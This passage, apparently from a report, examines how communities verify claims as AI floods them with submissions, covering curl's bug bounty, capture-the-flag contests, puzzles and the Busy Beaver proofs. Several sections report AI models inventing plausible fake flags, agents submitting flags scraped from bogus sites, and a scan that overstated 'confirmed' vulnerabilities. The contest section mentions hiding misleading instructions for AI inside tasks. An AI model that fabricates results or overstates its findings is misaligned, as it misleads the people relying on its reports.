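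DeMillo and Lipton's third objection holds up best, though they overstate it. They argue that a machine-checked proof gives the reader a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, learned more than that from Lean. He had written a 60-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer doubted the proof and advised him to formalise it. When he tried, he had to write out an assumption that the last step needed, and saw that the proof failed there because he had never proved the assumption. He had shown that a certain polynomial was not the square of another polynomial, but it could still take square values. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial, yet it equals 1 when t is 0.

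Researchers have also used some of the August results. Sienicki and Sienicki list two papers that build on the construction of non-sofic groups and one that greatly strengthens the result on the closest vector problem, the problem of finding the nearest point in a grid. DeMillo and Lipton consider a manuscript effectively worthless if a graduate student can't learn anything from it. The August manuscripts behind this work evidently passed that test, but people had helped to prepare them in ordinary prose.

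The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case, because Alpöge released no prose proof and wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his argument. Five days later, a rewrite had cut the Lean code to about 113,000 lines. Fukui also describes a 265-page guide that explains the central inequality but takes 13 assumptions for granted, and a proposal to collaborate on a proof that people can read. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected mathematicians to believe a theorem only after reading, simplifying and teaching its proof, but here that work has begun only after mathematicians accepted that the theorem is true.

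DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to pick one theorem and present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. The speaker would have to defend the formal definitions in front of specialists and answer their questions, which nobody had done for the Connes result during its first four weeks online. Getting a slot would prove nothing, since the society accepts all reasonable abstracts.

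## How do bug bounty programmes tell a real fault from a plausible report?

A maintainer can test a reported software fault by running the program, which is easier than finding a specialist in von Neumann algebras to check a proof. But a person still has to decide whether the result endangers anyone, just as someone has to check that a Lean theorem matches the original question.

### From report to payment

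Between April 2019 and January 2026, curl's bounty brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, as Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. A report that earned money went through six steps:

1. The reporter filed it privately on HackerOne, and someone on curl's security team answered. For the first 477 reports, the median wait was under an hour.
2. Team members read the code and the relevant protocol specification, tried the reproducer on different builds of curl, and questioned the reporter. They took a median of 36 hours to conclude that a report described a security problem.
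3. They checked whether anybody had already reported the same fault.
4. They rated its severity as low, medium, high or critical, often by comparing it with earlier faults. Reporters usually wanted a higher rating, and sometimes the team overruled them.
5. They fixed the fault, added a test for it, and published an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue.
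6. A sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the reporter about $500 for a low-severity fault, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one.

Since October 2026 the team has assessed less serious faults in public on GitHub, where anyone can object to a rating, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

Only 73 of the first 477 reports (about 15%) described a vulnerability. Another 92 described an ordinary bug, 311 described neither, and one was still under review. Stenberg didn't mind the junk much at that point, because he could dismiss most of it in a few minutes. He worried more about long, good-looking reports, which could take a long time to debunk.

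### What a reproducer can settle

Stenberg asks reporters for a self-contained reproducer, which developers later turn into the test for the fix. If a report lacks one, the maintainers have to write it. Writing a reproducer used to be a difficult part of the reporter's job, but by October 2026 Stenberg thought AI had reduced it to "just a prompt or two".

A reproducer for an invented fault should fail when the team runs it. For example, the crash described in the fake HTTP/3 report never happened, although Brockmeier reports that Stenberg still wasted far too much time on the report. A failed run doesn't prove a report is wrong, because some real faults appear only in one version of a program or on one operating system.

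A reproducer can also work and show curl doing what its documentation describes. A "zip bomb" is a small compressed file that expands to an enormous size. curl's documentation warns about this, but people kept reporting it as a security fault, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, one of his weekly emails. The reports were wrong about the vulnerability, but they led the team to improve curl. It eventually decided to make the limit on file size cover the expanded data too, partly because users already assumed that it did.

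AI systems make the same mistake. In May 2026, someone scanned curl's code with Anthropic's Mythos model and sent the team a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and one was an ordinary bug.

People can agree that a bug is real but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. A website's security certificate can cover a group of names, such as those ending in ".example.com". In late 2025 a reporter found that curl would wrongly accept such a certificate for the malformed name ".example.com", with nothing before the dot. The team fixed the bug on 8 December but refused to call it a vulnerability. The internet's naming system doesn't allow names like that, so an attacker would generally need access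 to the victim's system first.

The reporter appealed in February to MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and sided with curl on 24 June, more than six months after the fix. Running the reproducer again would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how dangerous the program's behaviour was.

Stenberg has good reason to be strict, because curl's code runs in roughly 30 billion installations and every CVE makes security teams around the world check and update their software. But maintainers also have an interest in calling their own bugs harmless, so an outside appeal is worth having even if it is this slow. Insiders also find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then decided that it was "just a bug", as he wrote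 in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

A working attack can show that a fault is real, but the team must still judge how often it would succeed on other systems. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a fault in the way curl uploads files. A malicious server could exploit it to run its own code on the user's computer. Tong supplied a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and curl's team confirmed the fault within hours. They rated it high rather than critical because the attack needs an upload of roughly the right size and a memory layout that varies between systems. Most attempts would probably just crash curl.

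Proposed changes to curl's code are much easier to screen than bug reports. About 200 automated jobs test each change, and nobody has to look at it until it passes. A maintainer can't write similar tests to check whether a bug endangers users.

### How curl tried to stop bad reports

Starting in 2025, the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell below 5%. Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. According to Brockmeier, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Stenberg also banned people who sent in AI-generated junk, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects a report as not applicable, but this does little to deter someone who can start again under another name.

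Public shaming worked a little better, though it didn't stop the reports. Most people who report faults to curl have never contacted the project before, and many use pseudonyms, so they have little reputation to lose. Many also sincerely believed that a chatbot had found a serious fault, so they had no reason to expect punishment.

Several people suggested charging a fee for each report, but Stenberg thought this would be unwelcoming and awkward to run. Instead, curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. This risked driving away good researchers as well as bad ones. By late 2024 the programme had made 69 payouts to 27 people, and one researcher, Harry Sintonen, had earned 25 of them.

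Stenberg suspected that money explained much of the rise in junk reports, but the evidence was mixed. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous year. Other open-source programmes that also paid, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails, had received about the same number or slightly fewer. After Stenberg's talk at FOSDEM, an audience member described a 600% increase in reports to a project that had never offered a bounty.

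### To GitHub and back

When curl stopped paying for reports, it also left HackerOne, partly to make the change obvious, and began taking reports through a private form on GitHub. The team gave up on the form after a month. GitHub emailed the full text of each report to its recipients, which could expose a fault before anyone had fixed it. Team members couldn't discuss a report without the reporter seeing their comments, and they couldn't label the AI-generated reports for later study.

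GitHub also gave the curl team no way to publish the reports it had rejected. The team prefers to publish every report, including the wrong ones, once it has dealt with them. Otherwise outsiders could see only the vulnerabilities it had accepted, and couldn't judge whether it had dismissed others too quickly. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, but curl's current policy is never to offer rewards.

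### Why the reports improved

curl received few reports in February. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that were valid had recovered to 15–16%. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

His explanation leaves out curl's decision to end payments, but he is probably right about the main cause. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend, according to *High-Quality Chaos*. curl's decision can't explain why reports to Firefox improved, though it may have discouraged some people who would have sent curl anything for a chance at $500.

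People kept finding real faults after curl ended payments. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 87 from the bounty in almost seven years. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 81 include faults found by companies that work directly with the project. One of them, Aisle, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person in curl's history. Stenberg partly credits the skilled people who support Aisle's AI tools. Aisle's staff have also written several dozen changes to curl's code.

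On 22 October, Stenberg wrote that bad AI reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the harder problem was now "high volume, high quality". The reports were still far too long, often hundreds of lines. Stenberg asks for a brief, human-written first paragraph, because a reporter who can't explain a fault in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it. This request is a quicker version of the test that van Doorn passed when Tao questioned his proof.

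### Evidence from 101 projects

curl is only one project, and an unusually well-known one. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit*, studied 120,918 bug reports that people had filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They picked 100 of the projects at random from 376 popular ones on GitHub and added the Linux kernel. A language model read each report and the discussion below it, and recorded how the reporter had used AI and whether maintainers had confirmed the bug. A second model repeated the work, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements. The reports came from public trackers and covered bugs of every kind, so the results may not carry over to private bounty programmes.

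The researchers found AI involvement in 3,000 reports. The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 1.9% in 2025 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In most of these cases, a person had run into a problem and used AI to explain or report it. But the number of bugs AI itself discovered rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

The true numbers must be higher, because the models could count AI use only where someone had mentioned or suspected it. People quickly stop mentioning it, as curl's disclosure question shows. Many reports in the comparison group probably involved AI too, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

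Maintainers confirmed 61% of the AI-involved reports they ruled on, compared with 51% of the others. This gap disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter. Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the confirmed share rose by about five percentage points per quarter. But the share of AI-involved reports without a verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. If maintainers increasingly judge only the most promising reports, the real improvement is smaller than it looks.

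A report's chance of being right varied with what the reporter used AI for. For a report that would otherwise have a 50% chance of being right, the study estimates a chance of about 69% if AI helped reproduce the fault (plausible range 54% to 81%) and about 59% if it helped diagnose the cause. If AI helped write the report, the estimate was 51%, which is no real difference.

This doesn't prove that using AI to reproduce a fault makes a report more reliable. Careful reporters may be more likely to run tests, and real faults are easier to reproduce than imaginary ones. But maintainers can still use such reproduction as a signal when sorting reports.

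Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 reproducers that were openly AI-made (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of others. Because 34 is a small sample, the size of the gap is very uncertain. A maintainer can reject a faulty reproducer and still confirm the bug, so the gap doesn't contradict the finding about reproduction. Even in reports that they confirmed, maintainers rejected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes.

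The researchers then submitted 53 reports of their own on bugs that AI had found through fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks). They reduced each input to the smallest version that still triggered the bug and ran it again on the latest version of the software. Colleagues checked that the test wasn't misusing the program. Every report disclosed the use of AI, and a person stayed available to answer questions.

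Maintainers confirmed 37 of the 53 reports (70%), rejected two and gave no verdict on the other 14. Liu and colleagues compare the 70% with a rate of about 26% for AI-discovered bugs in their dataset. That probably makes the method look better than it is, because maintainers often confirm bugs found through fuzzing anyway. Among fuzzing reports in the dataset that received a verdict, they confirmed 73%. The fairest comparison is with the 95% confirmed under the new method when only reports with a verdict are counted (37 of 39). That is still a big improvement, although the researchers had no control group and knew much more about bugs than a typical reporter.

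### Programmes that closed their doors

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027.

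Three weeks later, Stenberg wrote that curl's bad reports had practically gone. One possible explanation for the difference is that Google was still paying for reports and curl wasn't. That would support Stenberg's original suspicion about money, but Google's announcement didn't say what share of its reports were valid, and two programmes are too few to settle the question.

Google suggested that researchers try its other bounties or its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for a patch instead of a report lets a project run its tests on the submission and gets some of the repair work done.

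HackerOne also suspended a submission channel in 2026, according to Liu and colleagues. They cite an April article by Dark Reading, a security news site, which blamed an "AI-led remediation crisis" in the headline. Remediation means fixing faults, so the headline suggests a different problem from Google's.

### From rejecting reports to fixing faults

curl's figures show how the work changed:

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
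|---|---|---|---|
| First 477 reports, 2019 to 2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 2026, before November's scan | About 16% | About 43% | About 41% |
| Anthropic's 45 reports, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The middle row is approximate because it combines Stenberg's April figure for vulnerabilities with a later one for bugs. The valid rate is back to about where it was before AI, but the share of reports that describe a real defect of some kind rose from about 35% to 59%, and the number of reports rose too. The team had about two and a half defects to fix each month from the first 477 reports. At one report a day and the 2026 rates, it would have about 18, or seven times as many.

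The six-member security team finds that AI saves less time on fixing faults than on finding them. Some patches that came with Anthropic's reports were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and then write the fix. *curl on OSS-Scanner* counted 11 bugs from the batch that were still unfixed. Fixes also attract more reports, because when curl announces a vulnerability, researchers tell their AI tools to look for similar mistakes and for anything the fix missed.

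In July 2026 curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports. They used some of the time to review other people's proposed changes and work on neglected parts of the code. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then described the 22 vulnerabilities waiting for the October release. The number had grown to 24 by the time it shipped, according to Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0*. The release six weeks earlier had nine.

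Unjudged reports are a problem elsewhere too. In the study of 101 projects, maintainers replied to fewer than a fifth of the reports on AI-discovered bugs within 30 days. Projects closed 160 of the reports within 90 days. Of these, 96 had no clear verdict, including 71 with no comments at all, and some of the 96 probably described real bugs.

curl moved its less serious reports into the open on 26 October for this reason. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes that more people will share it. In recent years the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions below high severity, so the change covers most of them. It also gives attackers a little longer to exploit a fault before users receive the fix. He accepts that cost because the faults are minor and the maintainers are close to their limit.

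The curl team has also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. AI tools often find faults that depend on combinations of options no real application would use, and the team now treats more of these as ordinary bugs. It can't dismiss all minor vulnerabilities, because a reporter can appeal and another organisation can issue the CVE. The stricter standard lowers the valid rate, so the 11% for Anthropic's scanner isn't fully comparable with earlier figures.

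Anthropic's scanner also found September's serious upload fault, but Stenberg is considering whether curl should leave the scheme if most of what it sends remains trivial.

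## What does a correct answer prove in hacking contests and puzzle solving?

The organisers of a capture-the-flag contest (CTF) avoid most of the judgements that curl's security team has to make. They build the faulty programs themselves, so they already know that each fault is real and what an attacker could do with it. They also hide a flag behind each fault, and a server can check the flag instantly. But now that AI systems can find many of the flags, organisers have trouble knowing what they can infer about a team from a correct one.

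### How a server checks a flag

In most contests, every team gets the same tasks. Tang and colleagues explain that each task comes with a description and some files, such as a program or a recording of network traffic, and sometimes with a live service to attack. A player who exploits the weakness in a task can read the flag, a string such as `flag{th1s_1s_n0t_real}`. The server only has to compare what the player submits with the stored flag. If two teams have the same score, the faster one usually ranks higher.

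The server checks each answer, so wrong ones take the organisers almost no effort. In the undergraduate division of a March 2026 contest run from Santa Barbara, teams sent 284 correct flags and 2,318 incorrect ones, according to iCTF (2026). About 11% of the flags were correct, roughly the same as the share of valid reports among the 45 that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl. If a person had needed two hours to check each wrong flag, checking them all would have taken more than 4,600 hours.

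A correct flag is good evidence that somebody obtained the secret, since a long string is very hard to guess, but it doesn't show who. The player who submits it may have received it from another team or an AI agent, and may not know what the flaw was. Players also sometimes reach a flag through a mistake that the task's author never noticed. None of this mattered much when teams had little chance of getting the flag for a hard task without understanding it.

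Contest results are also weak evidence that AI can find useful faults outside contests. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) notes that security testers working for a client have no flag to confirm a finding. For example, a tester might find that anyone can read certain data, then learn that the client meant it to be public. curl's maintainers had the same problem with reproducers that worked but only showed documented behaviour.

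### How much AI can solve

BSides San Francisco runs an easy-to-medium contest with a first prize of $1,500. In 2025, only the winners came close to solving every task. In 2026, 16 teams solved every task, and at least 25 teams solved each task.

These figures come from a player at Include Security who entered both years. The player finished fifth alone in 2025 and estimates that the same effort without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. In 2026, the player instead opened several copies of Claude Code on a $100-a-month plan and told each to solve a task and keep track of its progress. This solved almost every task, but far too slowly to reach the top ten. By the player's account, the top-ten teams had programs that watched for new tasks, set several agents on each one and submitted any flag they found. The winners ran different models side by side, with another model passing useful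 discoveries between them.

Tang and colleagues tested AI agents at a 24-hour campus contest with 17 new tasks, so no agent could have read a published solution. The best of 12 combinations of agent and model cost $96.32 to run and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams.

Forty-one of the 95 human players used a chat assistant that recorded their messages. They gave it larger tasks as the contest went on, and some beginners kept repeating a request, hoping for a better answer. The researchers concluded that poor prompts often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. That would explain why agents that wrote their own prompts beat most of the teams. Players who knew little about hacking but had a lot of AI experience still got competitive scores, so a high score at this contest could reflect either skill.

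AI did less well on harder tasks. Include Security reports that AI couldn't solve most tasks on its own at top contests such as DEF CON, although the DEF CON evidence dates from August 2025. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) gave models credit for reaching checkpoints on the way to a flag, and the best of ten models reached 35% of them on average. Both results predate GPT-6 Astra and probably understate what AI can do now. In mid-2026, Debono thought GPT-5.5 could already solve in a single attempt anything players had once considered medium-hard (*Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, 2026).

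### What the picoCTF organisers measured

picoCTF is a contest for students and beginners run by Carnegie Mellon University. It drew 14,286 participants in 2026. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, compared its results over six years:

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | 71% | 88% | 81% | 100% |
| Points between first and fiftieth place | 5,150 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
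| Teams ranked 6 to 50 that finished within a day | 0% | 6% | 0% | 18% |

The top 50 teams solved every task in 2026, so only speed separated them. The median time to the first solution of a hard task fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes. That figure counts only the fastest team on each task, so a handful of automated teams could have brought it down. The success rate on hard tasks across all participants is better evidence of a widespread change. It rose from between 5% and 7% to over 18%.

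The platform can't detect which tools people use, so Kearns and colleagues had to consider other explanations. They say the tasks were as difficult as before. Leaked flags usually produce a late burst of solutions from weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solutions began as soon as the contest opened.

They also argue that if entrants had simply been more talented, both newcomers and returning players would have done better, but newcomers improved while returning players struggled. Before AI tools were common, 84% of returning players raised their percentile rank, compared with only 41% after 2023. This argument is weaker than it looks because a percentile depends on everyone else's score, so returning players would slip if unusually strong newcomers arrived, with or without AI. AI is still the most likely cause, because students rarely learn within a year to do in five minutes what used to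 take the fastest of them 40.

Some players also let agents submit flags without reviewing them. Some of these agents found websites that claimed to list picoCTF's flags, copied fake ones and submitted them. The players then contacted the organisers, some to contest their disqualification, saying they hadn't meant to cheat, and others to ask them to have the websites taken down. The server rejected the fake flags, but the players had relied on it to do all their checking.

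### What RITSEC did about cheating

RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, banned players from using AI to solve tasks in its 2026 contest and tried hard to catch those who did. Players could ask a chatbot to explain a general idea but couldn't show it a task's files.

The organisers wrote several tasks that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but that a model could work out at once, and they looked more closely at any team that solved one much faster than a person would. They also required teams to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so a team couldn't explain a sudden burst by saying it had saved up its flags. When a team looked suspicious, the organisers asked it to describe its solutions. Players who had done the work were happy to talk about it, while most of the others sent flawlessly formatted reports that contained no opinions.

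Wrong flags gave the clearest evidence of AI use. A model that can't solve a task but has the flag format will often generate a plausible fake, and a careless player will submit it. Nobody working through the task would arrive at the same string. RITSEC immediately disqualified teams that submitted these fakes and handled appeals afterwards.

RITSEC disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams. About 20 appealed, and one succeeded. Thirty-six of the top 50 teams on CTFtime, a worldwide ranking, took part, and RITSEC disqualified 28 of them. The organisers had time to investigate only teams near the top of the scoreboards, so they probably missed many others. Checking the flags took no effort, but to find out how teams got them, the organisers had to go through the leading teams' submissions every few hours.

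The organisers believed staff at two AI companies, Anthropic and Z.ai, had run two of the banned teams. Anthropic has said it enters Claude in contests to learn how good AI is becoming at hacking. That is worth knowing, but the company could have tested Claude on the same tasks without taking a place on a scoreboard meant for people. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and told the organisers it was adding safeguards.

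### Banning AI, or giving it a division of its own

LakeCTF bans all AI tools, from agents to autocomplete, except translation software. Its organisers considered allowing only free models, but decided that these might soon be good enough to solve the tasks too. They also wanted a rule that nobody could misunderstand. They say they won't enforce the ban. Players use their own computers and could run a model offline. The organisers point out that rules against sharing flags and getting outside help have always depended on trust too.

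RITSEC's experience casts doubt on that confidence, at least about the strongest teams. Some of the teams it disqualified hadn't read the rules, but others had members who used AI and lied to their teammates about it.

UMassCTF (2026) offered a separate "Old Fashioned" division with the same tasks, its own scoreboard and no prizes. Players could ask a chatbot questions or get help with a script, but they couldn't hand a whole task to an agent. This division also ran on the honour system, which had a better chance of working here because anyone who wanted a prize could use agents openly in the regular division. The Old Fashioned rule is less clear than LakeCTF's, though, because players may disagree about when help with a script becomes handing over the task.

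Organisers who want to enforce a ban have plenty of tools, most of them easy to defeat. Apvrille (2026), in *CTFs and AI*, lists more than 30 measures, including these:

| Measure | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Block AI websites on the venue's Wi-Fi | Players can use a mobile connection |
| Provide laptops with no internet access | They cost money, and players prefer their own |
| Disqualify teams that solve tasks very quickly | Teams can wait before submitting |
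| Ask teams to report AI use with each flag | Teams can lie |
| Hide misleading instructions for AI in a task | Each trick works for only a couple of months |
| Put the task on a device with no network connection | Few kinds of task suit it |

Apvrille found that the last measure worked well at Ph0wn, a French contest. The 2026 edition included tasks on the Minitel, a terminal that French households used before the web. The measure would be no use to an online contest with thousands of players.

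### Asking for more than a flag

Organisers can also ask players to explain how they got a flag, but written explanations are losing their value because, as Apvrille notes, AI is good at producing them too. RITSEC's organisers could still recognise most AI-written explanations but weren't sure they would be able to in six months.

Questioning players in person is more reliable, but it takes time. If picoCTF's organisers spent ten minutes with each of their 2,978 teams, they would need almost 500 hours. Questioning only the 50 teams that tied for first place would take a little over eight hours. Someone who had prepared with a chatbot could still pass, but only by learning how the solution worked. Kearns and colleagues suggest moving serious competition to classrooms and local events, where people can agree on their own rules about AI and see one another work.

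iCTF added tasks built around AI agents, which made up 16 of the 39 in its high-school division. Organisers of such tasks don't need to keep AI out, so they have little to enforce. But they still can't tell from a flag how much of the work the student did.

Debono wants to change the scoring instead. He argues that when every strong team can solve every task, the ranking depends on luck and on how much each team can spend on AI. In mid-2026, OtterSec set up the Save CTFs Fund, a $100,000 commitment to contests that measure how good a solution is and not just whether it works. In a task Debono ran that June, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server and then write cheats and bots to beat the other teams' players. Teams could use AI, and their results in the game showed who had done better.

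Debono thought the ranking reflected each team's effort well. He admits he doesn't know how to do the same for cryptography or web tasks, and that teams ended up competing partly by exploiting the format.

Grading alone may not keep human skill important. Apvrille suggests tasks such as writing the shortest possible program, because AI isn't yet very good at them. Debono thinks these tasks are already doomed, since models are excellent at improving a score step by step. He gives the example of a contest in which teams play against one another, so a player can still win by noticing something the other teams and their AI systems missed.

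### Players who welcome AI

Many players don't want organisers to protect them from AI. In Apvrille's survey of players at Ph0wn 2026, 30% just wanted to win, and another 30% wanted to learn and took their time over a few tasks, in both cases with or without AI. A further 20% saw AI as a new way of solving tasks that required different skills. Only about 10% said that AI ruined the fun, and another 10% said they didn't use it. Of the requests for future tasks, 70% were for ones involving AI.

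Apvrille concludes that 80% of players have no problem with AI. That is a little generous, because someone who wants to learn "with or without AI" may still mind losing to an agent. The survey also missed anyone who had already given up on contests, and Apvrille doesn't say how many people answered. Still, it is useful to compare with LakeCTF's claim that nearly everyone agrees there is a problem. The organisers had heard from their finalists, who have the most to lose when a ranking stops measuring their skill.

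AI also didn't make the Ph0wn tasks trivial. For every task, some teams said AI had helped and others said it hadn't. One team solved a task called Sploosh Kaboom 2 entirely automatically, while three said AI had been no help. Fewer than 30% of players had a paid AI account, so money probably mattered less than it did at BSides San Francisco.

Beginners may gain the most. Tang and colleagues saw some players with little or no contest knowledge use the assistant to learn the ideas they lacked and then solve tasks they couldn't otherwise have attempted. At picoCTF, half of the US middle and high school teams solved at least one hard task in 2026, up from about a fifth the year before. The scores can't distinguish students who learned something from those who only copied a flag.

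### Puzzles with an answer checker

Puzzle hunts also have a stored answer, but it is usually a word or phrase, which is much easier to guess than a flag. Limits on guesses, like the one at Puzzle University, stop people from trying a whole dictionary. Hunt solvers have long accepted that a correct answer doesn't prove a team solved the puzzle. The answers to several puzzles are often needed for a final one, and a team that has nearly finished the final puzzle can work backwards to a missing answer. Solvers call this backsolving and generally consider it clever.

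Advent of Code, a series of programming puzzles published each December, gives different players different data and checks the result each player's program computes. This makes it harder to copy answers, but a player can still give the whole puzzle to an AI system. The site's creator, Eric Wastl, asks people not to, though the checker can't detect whether they have. In 2024, some people at the top of the global leaderboard finished puzzles faster than anyone could have read them. Wastl removed that leaderboard in 2025, mainly because of the stress it caused and how seriously people took it. Players can still compare times with friends on private leaderboards, much as Kearns and colleagues recommend for capture-the-flag contests.

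On Puzzling Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the person who posts a puzzle usually knows the answer and can confirm it. In February 2024, the site's parent network, Stack Exchange, announced that all its sites would by default require people to cite AI as the source of AI-generated answers. Individual sites can be stricter, as MathOverflow is. A citation helps readers decide whom to credit, but the person who posted the puzzle doesn't need it to check the answer.

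### Kryptos: the right text without the code

For most of the history of Kryptos, anyone who thought they had decoded its last passage had to ask Jim Sanborn, the artist who made it. He charged $50 to look at each guess, according to *Inside the Messy, Accidental Kryptos Reveal*. Each check was easy, because he only had to compare the guess with the text he had encrypted, but he had to do it himself thousands of times. Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions* (2025) reported that by March 2025 he was saying the numbers had "increased dramatically" as people turned to chatbots. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the guesses came from AI.

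Every guess was wrong until September 2025, when the journalist Jarett Kobek sent Sanborn the correct text. Sanborn was shocked. He was about to auction the solution and had hoped that the buyer would take over checking guesses. Then he spoke to Kobek and a fellow journalist, Richard Byrne, and learned that they had found the text in the Smithsonian's Archives of American Art rather than by breaking the code. Kobek had read in the auction notice that the archives held some of the Kryptos papers.

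If Kryptos had been a CTF task, a server would have awarded the points to the people who found the message in an archive. Sanborn insisted in November that the passage "has not been solved or decrypted", according to Scientific American's *Final Clues to Mystery of CIA Kryptos Puzzle Released*. To a codebreaker he is right, because reading the message doesn't reveal how to get it from the 97 letters on the sculpture. Somebody who had broken the code could describe the method, and other people could apply it to the same letters to check whether it produced the message. A successful check would show much more than the text alone, just as a reproducer shows more than a description of a software fault.

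Kobek and Byrne have kept the text private, and in February 2026 they still had no plans to publish it, according to Smithsonian magazine (2026). Other solvers therefore still need a person or program that has the answer to check their guesses. A verifier like the one Paradigm describes could save a person from reading thousands of guesses, but if it checks only the text, it will accept a copy from the archives as well as a genuine decryption.

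### The Busy Beaver Challenge: checking without an answer key

The Busy Beaver Challenge is an open online collaboration whose members work on questions that nobody can answer in advance. They study Turing machines, which are very simple model computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a short table of rules. Some machines eventually stop and others run for ever. BusyBeaverWiki, the project's reference site, defines the central quantity as follows:

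**BB(n) = the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that stops, starting from a blank tape**

A machine's number of states determines the size of its rule table. The values start small, with BB(2) = 6, BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107, but BB(5) is 47,176,870. To find a value, people have to determine which machines stop. They can often show that a machine stops by running it, but showing that it never stops takes a proof, because a machine that has run for a trillion steps might stop on the next one.

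In June 2024, the Busy Beaver Challenge proved the value of BB(5) in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The proof covers about 180 million machines and takes roughly ten hours to check on an ordinary laptop, according to the project's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. A contributor known as mxdys wrote the proof, using work by more than ten others, and independent experts confirmed that the formal statement matched the intended claim.

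Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim is easier here than for the Erdős problems, because most claims are that a particular machine never stops. Once experts have approved the formal definition of a machine, contributors can reuse it for thousands of claims.

The project also records claims that nobody has formalised, but it counts them separately. In March 2026, its list for BB(6) had 1,159 undecided machines if informal proofs count and 1,187 if only proofs checked in Rocq count, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly report, *TMBR* (2026). That month Jason Yuen used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that the last 140 undecided programs in a related problem never stop, which, according to the report, "tentatively" proves the value he was looking for.

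The number of undecided BB(6) machines fell from 1,064 in late July to 608 on 30 October. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the growing use of AI was a large factor in September's progress. Under the project's guidance, contributions should be reproducible and verifiable, and in practice members hold AI-assisted proofs to the same standard as other proofs. In September, a contributor called prurq used Aristotle and GPT-6 on another list of 60 machines and, in the words of the monthly report, "claimed" to have solved 21 of them.

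Confirmation can be quick. On 4 September, a user of the project's Discord server claimed to have proved that one BB(6) machine never stops, and mxdys confirmed it in Rocq the next day. But someone has to translate each informal proof into Rocq, and mxdys does much of that work.

AI can also help check a result. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July to translate the BB(5) proof into Lean, except for the arguments for two difficult machines, which were translated by 25 July. Two separate proof assistants have now accepted the result, so a fault in one kernel alone would no longer undermine it.

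A checked proof can be poor evidence of what an AI system can do alone. In February 2026, the project's founder told the Lean community that Claude had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a proof of BB(4). All but four of its proofs differed from the originals, and nearly all were shorter. But the original proof was in Claude's training data, and Claude had guessed which problem it was working on.

The project also labels results that depend on unchecked AI-written programs. In September, a contributor reduced the undecided cases in one problem from 6.7 million to 231,432. The monthly report also gives a lower count, 10,838, for readers who also accept the results of AI-written deciders, which are programs that sort machines automatically.

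## Which limits on submissions help?

The iCTF server rejected more than 2,300 wrong flags without taking up anyone's time. When people check claims, every wrong one takes hours they could have spent on a right one, so many communities have started to limit who can submit, how often they can submit, or how much AI help they can use.

### More claims than checkers

A team with *H* hours of expert time a week can check *H*/*a* claims a week if each check takes *a* hours, however many claims arrive. With 40 hours and two hours per check, the team can check 20 claims, so if 60 arrive that week, 40 go unchecked.

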